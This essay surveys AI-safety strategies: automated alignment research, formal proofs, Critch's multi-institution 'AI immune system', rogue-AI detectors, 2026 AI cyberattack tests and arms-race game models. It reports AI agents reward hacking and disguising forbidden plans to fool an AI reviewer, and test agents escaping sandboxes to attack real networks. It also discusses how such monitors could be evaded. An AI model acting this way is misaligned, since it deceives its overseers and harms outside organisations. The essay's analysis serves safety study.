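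The plan also requires many such assessments in a row. If each has a 95% chance of being right, ten have only a 60% chance of all being right. Later generations might catch earlier errors, which would improve these odds, but a scheming generation that had wrongly passed its assessment would have a strong motive to hide them.

### Why proofs don't settle it

AI systems have proved difficult theorems, and nobody has to trust the systems to accept the results. A fairly simple program could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even if nobody could follow it and whatever goals the AI that wrote it might have had. It would be very useful if an AI could prove in the same way that its successor was safe.

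Arbital describes an extreme version of this idea, an AI that can only submit proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A checker reports whether each proof is valid, and no other information gets out. Such a system has hardly any opportunity to manipulate people. But in the dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a character named Bob points out that every restriction also reduces what the AI's makers gain if they succeed. Bob sees little use in an AI that only answers questions, unless people ask it how to build molecular machines, in which case he thinks the restriction achieves very little.

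*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a response to *AGI Ruin*, tried to save the idea by proposing to keep a possibly hostile AI in a sealed system and use interactive proofs, in which a checker questions the AI until the checker is convinced. This would let people get solutions to problems they can state mathematically. One reader replied that people would learn only whether a problem had a solution.

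A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a formal statement of the problem, and somebody has to write that statement. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, though it remains unproved. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to do what people intend. It would have to cover a network of billions of numbers, the world in which the network acts, and what people want from it. If the statement left out something important, a proof checker would accept a valid proof that a lethal system was safe. People would still have to make the fuzzy judgment of whether they had asked for the right theorem.

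Proofs can help with narrower parts of the problem. For instance, an AI might prove that the software confining a dangerous model is free of a certain kind of flaw. That would make the model easier to contain, but wouldn't show what it would do if somebody let it out.

### Researchers that cheat

Automated researchers also sometimes cheat. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks but hadn't predicted any of them, and when they patched their system, the agents found new ones. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was harmless, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score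 by chance. But in a few cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer.

Cheating can spread when AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents could report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

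Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the cheats left in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat too, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. But most agents ignored a warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so how a model responds to cheating may depend on the setting as well as the model.

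Something similar happened at Google DeepMind, though nobody had planted a way to cheat. The company gave 100 agents 71 open problems in mathematics and told them not to cheat. According to the company's paper, which Import AI (2026) quotes, they solved 37 properly in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Constantin (2026) reported in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that about 14% of the agents cheated and a quarter reported the cheaters.

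None of these agents was trying to take over the world, and the researchers noticed what had happened. But this is still a problem for the plan, which relies on large groups of agents building on one another's accepted work. A better grader would immediately expose the 34 false solutions in mathematics, but people might not have a better grader for a fuzzy alignment problem.

### The same skills make AI more capable

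*TasteVal* measures whether AI can decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. For each problem, the AI describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the AI uses the results to design the next one. This separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt can use one AI chip for up to 40 hours.

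The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

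The problems all come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none that contained a truly new idea. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the problems may not have required one.

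An AI with good experimental judgement can help make models safer, but it can also help make them more capable, and most of the problems in *TasteVal* concern capability. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because the problems are much smaller and tidier than real research at an AI company.

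If AI speeds up alignment research and capabilities research equally, it doesn't change which finishes first. If alignment would take human researchers 20 years and dangerous AI would take ten, making both ten times faster cuts those times to two years and one. People would also have less time to pass laws or notice warnings. To change the order, AI has to help alignment more, or people have to hold back capabilities research, which is why Carlsmith included restraint among his security factors.

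AI may help alignment research less than capabilities research. Chen and colleagues suggest that the harder alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow, whereas feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Work intended for safety may also advance capabilities. A reader of *TASTE* complained that it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research judgement, which Anthropic could then train its models to improve on. One of its creators replied that skill at one kind of hard-to-check research may not transfer easily to others. If so, training on the benchmark would advance capabilities less, but it would also be harder to train a good alignment researcher on anything except alignment research.

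### Whether this is a weak pivotal act

Like Arbital's fifty uploads, automated researchers could count as pivotal without solving alignment themselves. A large group of them would qualify if people could trust it on conceptual questions and it greatly raised the chance of a solution. Nobody has built such a group. Existing AI systems can work cheaply and continuously on the measurable parts of the problem, which is a useful small step of the kind Christiano had in mind.

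The experiments therefore don't refute the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but they weaken Yudkowsky's second argument for it, since the agents outdid people largely by making many more attempts. How much alignment research can be done this way depends on how much of it researchers can turn into problems with a reliable score. If they can't do this for most of it, an AI will need very good judgement to make progress, and people will struggle to check that judgement.

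Even a complete solution would help only where developers used it. In the card game, if a new method turns nine-tenths of the black aces red, the original figures of 1% good and 9% bad imply that the chance of the first ace being red rises from 10% to 91%. But this assumes the game ends with the first ace because the first good superintelligence protects everyone from later bad ones. If it only does what its owners ask, the game continues, and a developer who ignored the method eventually draws a black ace.

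Companies would probably adopt a method that was cheap and made their products more reliable, as they have adopted much of today's alignment training. A method that made a system slower, weaker or a year late would put the first company to use it at a disadvantage. Its inventors could publish it but would still need some way to persuade or compel other companies to use it.

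## Defences built by many institutions

In June 2022, two months after he criticised plans to disable rivals by force, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed another way to reach the same result. He thought that humanity needs a large change of course, but that no single company or AI has to make all of it. He used "pivotal outcome" for a state of affairs that puts humanity on a safer path. An institution that imposes such an outcome by itself performs a pivotal act, while several states and companies that each bring about part of it carry out a pivotal process.

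Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists. Yudkowsky concluded from this that somebody must learn to run a dangerous AI safely, but Critch concluded that nobody should attempt the whole job alone.

### The AI immune system

Critch's example was an "AI immune system" with two parts. The first is a much more secure internet, including satellites and household devices. The second is a network of emitters that can knock out electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse whenever equipment appears to be running rogue AI agents. One company might design the emitters, and various governments might install them on their own territory. Critch asked readers to assume that this would be enough, since he only wanted to discuss how it could come about. He admitted that the proposal needed a lot more detail.

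Critch thought a process would be safer than a single act because it can change the world piece by piece, which should give people a chance to notice that one part works badly before everyone copies it. He also thought it would be easier, because it avoids the fear and distrust he expected a company to create by planning to use force. The chief executive of such a company would have to wonder whether an employee might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. Critch did not predict that humanity would manage the coordination.

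Building defences piece by piece works better for the first part of the immune system than for the second. A hospital benefits from securing its network even if no other hospital does so, but the emitters help only where somebody has installed them and is prepared to use them. Even if countries with 95% of the world's compute took part, a careless developer could still work in the countries with the other 5%, and an escaped AI could copy itself there.

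### Yudkowsky's questions

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague, and that burning all GPUs was at least a frank example. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break into it even through physical faults in the chips. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones.

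These questions about the emitters are fair, but they are weaker objections to better network security, which does not require a dictatorship. Even the emitters would not need a single operator if each government ran its own. Force becomes necessary when countries refuse, and Critch's essay has no answer for that case.

One reader wondered whether any practical route to a pivotal outcome must include something that people in mainstream politics won't discuss. If so, dividing the work among many institutions would spread responsibility without making the work acceptable.

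Another commenter welcomed pivotal processes but objected to ruling out pivotal acts in advance. He pointed out that a policy can be "safer" because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or because a disaster from any cause is less likely to follow it. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. He expected careful AGI projects to be slower than careless ones anyway, so he was reluctant to slow them further with partners, committees and approvals. He also worried that a plan with many steps and participants makes it harder to see which part is supposed to save the world and whether that part works.

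His critic answered that thinking in terms of pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual measures, such as a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it worked and won over a fifth of the remaining developers each year, about a third would still be careless after five years and about a tenth after ten. That would help a great deal if the danger grows with the number of careless developers, but much less if one is enough to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, unless the others could also protect themselves.

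### Whether the monitors could be secure

Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of its chips. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems replied that security researchers exaggerate such attacks. Researchers had reproduced Rowhammer dozens of times in eight years, but the commenter knew of no criminal or spy who had used it. A computer that runs only fixed code, accepts very few inputs and checks its results against those of two other computers is effectively impossible to hack, and people can build one without help from a superhuman AI.

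A detector for rogue AI can't be that simple, because it has to examine whatever the suspect sends. The engineer accepted this and sketched a design to limit the damage an attack could do. Many front-line computers would inspect internet traffic. Each could send only short alerts in a fixed format to a central machine with no connection to the wider internet. Regular signals would show that the front-line computers were still running, and a person would review every alert before anyone acted on it. An attacker who took over a front-line computer could perhaps forge or suppress an alert, but could not easily reach the central machine.

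The engineer was more worried that the detector would fail without anyone attacking it. Nobody had explained what behaviour counts as evidence of a rogue AI, or how to tell it apart from that of criminals, intelligence agencies or researchers testing a network's security. A mistake could be very serious. The engineer thought even a non-nuclear pulse weapon would need explosives, so using one on a suspect computer in China or Russia would amount to firing a missile at that country.

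The other commenter set out four possibilities:

- An imprecise detector that acts readily will shut down everybody's computers.
- An imprecise detector that acts reluctantly will miss a rogue AI.
- A precise detector that nobody updates must have been right from the start about AI systems that did not yet exist.
- A precise detector that people keep updating gives a rogue AI a new target, since it can attack the updates or the people who write them.

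The number of false alarms depends on how many computers the system covers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector checks a billion computers once a day and wrongly flags one in ten million. It will raise 100 false alarms a day. If it checks only 10,000 large data centres, it will raise about one every three years, and people can investigate each one thoroughly. Monitoring only data centres is far more practical, but it works only if a dangerous AI can't run anywhere else. The detector also has to catch the AI early because, as the same commenter observed, the AI might look like an ordinary research project until it had the resources to disable the emitters.

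David Dalrymple, an AI researcher, proposes instead to check an AI's actions before it takes them. People write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify the outcomes they want to rule out. The AI must then prove that, according to the model, its plan's chance of causing such an outcome is below an agreed limit. A separate program checks the proof. Dalrymple developed the idea in the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

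This is easier than proving that an AI will always do what people intend, because the model can be limited to something engineers understand well, such as a power grid. Many operators could also adopt it separately, as Critch wanted. But a model of the grid that leaves out the staff offers no protection against an AI that bribes or deceives them. The method also restrains only AI systems whose owners use it, so somebody else would have to deal with the rest.

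### Good AI against bad AI

Instead of a detector, people might rely on aligned AI systems to protect them from misaligned ones, though Byrnes worries that attackers may have an advantage over defenders and that people may not trust the aligned systems.

One reason to think attack is easier is what *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "many-to-one" problem. An attacker needs only one of the many weak points that a defender has to secure. If a defender has 1,000 systems, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. This matters most when a single break-in can destroy everything. A defender who can contain and repair the damage may survive quite a few break-ins. However, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* warns that people overestimate how easily new technology alone can give defenders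 the advantage.

In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen considered an AI that guards his home. It can't wait for an attack, because another AI could cut off the power or destroy its chips with a laser. He argued that to protect the house reliably, it would have to monitor and control a very large part of the world, perhaps all of it. If he is right, a good AI strong enough to protect everyone would be close to a singleton, and Yudkowsky's questions about who controls the emitters would apply to it too.

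Byrnes's point about trust has support from people who defend networks. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. His reasoning, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), was that attackers quickly learn whether an attack has worked, and automated systems use that kind of feedback well. Defenders often get no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent, so a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

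The NCSC is nevertheless building a system called Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical national infrastructure. It resembles the first part of Critch's immune system. Chismon said that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and advised organisations to start with low-risk jobs such as summarising intelligence for human analysts.

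### Attackers in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In its April tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which took five months to build and contained no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

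GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive had expected the network to resist for much longer.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But real networks are larger and contain old, forgotten equipment that may be easier to break into. AISI also thought that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models'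 results.

AI has had less success against the hardest targets. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" problems, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

Defenders may not have long before such abilities spread. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best models anyone can download were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model could match its hacking ability between about March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in ability.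 If they do, a company's safeguards won't help much, because people who have downloaded a model can remove them.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 many institutions had to respond at once to a weakness in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. Researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024, but its maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026 a security team called Calif, using AI, worked out how to use two flaws to take over servers. Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, and over the following months Calif and the foundation quietly arranged for the biggest web hosts to get fixes before attackers learned the details. Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that this had probably saved many servers.

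The flaws did not stay completely secret. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public fix. Somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. A description of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the PHP team released its repairs the next day. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) described updating more than 300 websites within 24 hours, using an inventory of each site's software. It also reported that a researcher had broken into an unprotected server, set up as a prize, in about 19 hours and then published the method.

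Many operators were less prepared and spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Anyone who took a week to install it would have been exposed for most of that week to attackers who could copy the published method.

Arghire reported mass activity by attackers soon after the fixes came out, but Whittaker, writing nine days after the release, had seen no wave of successful break-ins. Both reports can be true if most attempts failed. Whittaker attributed the outcome partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and warned that millions of websites and servers were still vulnerable. By December, people in the industry were debating whether they had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) took up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

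This was a small pivotal process of the sort Critch had in mind. A security team, a nonprofit, hosting companies and thousands of website owners each did part of the work, and none of them could command the others. But they knew exactly what was wrong, had months to prepare, and faced attackers who mostly didn't know where to look. An attacker able to find such flaws within hours would leave no time to prepare. The case also suggests that old bugs can become dangerous all at once, when a better AI can exploit faults that people had reasonably ignored. The effort also depended on an organisation with very little money that has not gained contributors as bug reports have increased.

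### Whether defence is keeping pace

For much of 2026, defenders seemed to be keeping up. The head of the NCSC said in November that the makers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

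Those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC thought that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them, and that the attackers' tools were easy to detect. This is encouraging for Critch, because many separate, unremarkable improvements would stop most of what today's attackers do. It is much weaker evidence about defending against an AI that looks for new ways in, as the OpenAI models did in Zero Energy. After that result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Large organisations would find that hard even if every patch were available.

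### Test agents in other people's systems

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real computer systems while their developers or outside evaluators were testing their hacking abilities. Martin reported in September that most used simple means, such as exposed passwords.

The best-known case was more sophisticated. In July an OpenAI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this as the moment an AI showed it could carry out a complete real-world attack by itself. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

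During a routine AISI test, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI has also found that GPT-6 Astra makes unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

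These incidents make the engineer's question about detection more urgent. The testers wanted the agents to attack something, but the agents went further than the testers had allowed. An authorised test and an escaped agent might look identical to an outside monitor until the agent entered somebody else's network. It is also worrying that one of the institutions best placed to run a shared monitoring system lost control of agents in its own test.

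Better passwords and stronger test environments could prevent many such incidents, and AISI announced changes to its test environment in October. A developer can also stop an agent by switching off the model behind it, as long as the model runs only on the developer's computers. If the model had copied itself elsewhere, or the developer refused to switch it off, somebody else would have to intervene. If the computers were in a country that refused to intervene, Critch's process would need a way to make that country comply.

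## One country using its lead to stop the others

A process shared among many institutions stalls when a country refuses to take part. A state far enough ahead in AI might be able to make other countries comply, or prevent them from building superintelligence. It would need less from its AI than a small team would, because it already has an army, spies and diplomats, but it would also face rivals with nuclear weapons.

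The nearest precedent is the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States first considered giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal completed a plan for international control, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had drafted. They didn't believe inspectors could police national programmes. They wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, with its plants spread among countries so that no country would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last of several stages. The plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate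 punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946. His speech began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it. He wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then walk away. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviets had only two cards to play, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

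Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All atomic bombs would be destroyed within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Historians think Moscow expected the proposal to be rejected. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, recounts that negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the commission closed in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency took up part of the work in 1957.

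Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union, and Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in a book summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, add that cooperation became politically ruinous for President Truman once the public learned about Soviet atomic spies.

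Many American officials also expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, about seven years longer than it did. Two of the government's leading science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

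Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Several American generals favoured force, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum: Moscow must accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants to American bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued along similar lines. One audience member remembered him calling for a nuclear attack, but according to Perkins (1994), in the early years after the war Russell wanted only to threaten war so that the Soviets would accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Russell and Eliot proposed something close to a pivotal act by a state, in which the leading country uses a temporary advantage to impose a lasting ban.

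The United States could not have carried out the threat easily. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. It didn't know where the Soviet atomic sites were, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. The American public was tired of war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's reading room, describes a moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason for restraint. Gentile, writing about early American war planning, found that the idea of preventive war was widespread, but that leaders often advocated it cryptically because it went against the ideal of never striking first. Nobody can tell how closely they would have kept to that ideal if an attack had looked easy.

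Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have become a realistic option if American leaders had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known more about where it was. This makes the precedent less reassuring for AI, because a government that expected its lead to last only months would not be complacent, and its AI might help it find the targets. If the government could also disable those targets without killing anyone, the moral objection would be weaker.

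AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so the second nuclear power could make itself fairly safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further gains in AI capability would likewise stop being useful. Private companies build most AI, and Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes laboratories that increasingly rival states in power and reach. Governments in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but there might be no comparable demonstration of superintelligence until it was too late.

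A lead in AI probably would not be enough by itself for one country to stop a determined rival. The United States could not do so when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. It would also have needed many more bombs, good intelligence and a public willing to fight.

### The case for racing

Supporters of an AI race expect superintelligence to provide what the bomb didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct their argument from four assumptions:

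1. Somebody can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, because AGI can do most work and so speeds up the economy, science and weapons development together.
3. A country's safety depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing already, or probably will.

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added an argument from safety. He argued that if democracies and dictatorships are nearly tied, each will neglect safety for fear of the other. A comfortable democratic lead would let the United States first slow down and take care at the most dangerous moment, and then hold other countries back. He thought only American leadership could realistically produce a system to stop superintelligence from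 spreading.

The idea has official support in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing to AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, and the government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the assumptions for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is against a country's own interest. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AGI could take over, or somebody could misuse an aligned one. A country that feared falling behind could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand so much to AI that they lost control without any system disobeying them. Solving alignment directly addresses only the first. The others require laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time no matter how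 capable the AI is.

A race also leaves less time for alignment. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become much less useful, since a country that can't risk falling behind is unlikely to stop when a test shows it should.

The leading country might also not be far enough ahead to stop the others. A system 15 generations more advanced than its rivals might overpower them when a system one generation ahead could not. Military strength may depend on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build even with excellent designs. Rivals can also steal the leader's technology. In 2025 the leading AI companies generally stood at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful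 state. Soviet spies got valuable information out of the Manhattan Project even though the army ran it, and someone who stole a trained model would have the finished product rather than a description of it.

A rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, might still give one country a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its AI systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

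Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a game between two countries. In the version that favours racing, each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They then reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because of the doubts about a decisive advantage.

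With these changes, a country whose rival holds back no longer gains by racing, but it doesn't lose either. If its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country that treats its rival's choice as fixed might as well race. The case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's.

If a rival is certain to race when we do, racing gives us a payoff of 1. Holding back gives us 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, so holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. With the original payoffs, that probability would have to be more than two-thirds. Only the ranking of the payoffs is meaningful in the paper, so these thresholds are only illustrative, but they show why each government's choice depends so much on what it believes about the other.

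In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no real race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little and many advanced models were free to download. They worried that American talk of a race could start one. Segal, writing in 2026, treats the United States and China as already racing. If he is right, a government that wants restraint has to persuade its rival to stop, which is harder than not provoking it.

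### How much safety a racer gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition affects caution. In the model, *n* teams, which could be companies or countries, each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

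A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. In return it accepts an extra risk of disaster, *ε*, in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

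*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Take two teams with *μ* = 1 and full enmity. Each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, they choose complete safety. With five teams at full enmity, safety falls to one-fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The paper's formulas give these results for *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
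|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how strong they are than when they know nothing about anyone's strength. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team also knows its rivals' strength, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake it.

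For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's advantage is 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake only by going below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake, and the leader has no reason to cut its safety further. With an advantage of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

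This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a bigger lead allows more caution. But the teams in the model get their capability by luck. A real country has to work for its lead, and if its rival works equally hard in response, the gap may stay the same while the two become more hostile. The model also leaves out most of what governments might do about a race. Its teams can't agree to stop, and they can't attack or inspect a competitor's project, so they can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) used other games to study a race between countries and found that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

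*Racing to the Precipice* also models the race only until the first AI succeeds. A country that wanted to use its success to stop all the others would still have to stop them after that point.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals wouldn't let the leader get that far. They expect states to settle into "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a counterpart to the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a situation in which any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would face preventive sabotage. Rivals would start with covert interference,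 move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

No country would need a lead for this. The aim is to take away the value of having one, and with it the reason to race. For that to work, several things have to be true at the same time:

- Rivals can detect a dangerous project early enough to act.
- They can do it serious damage, which mostly means that it depends on large data centres they can reach.
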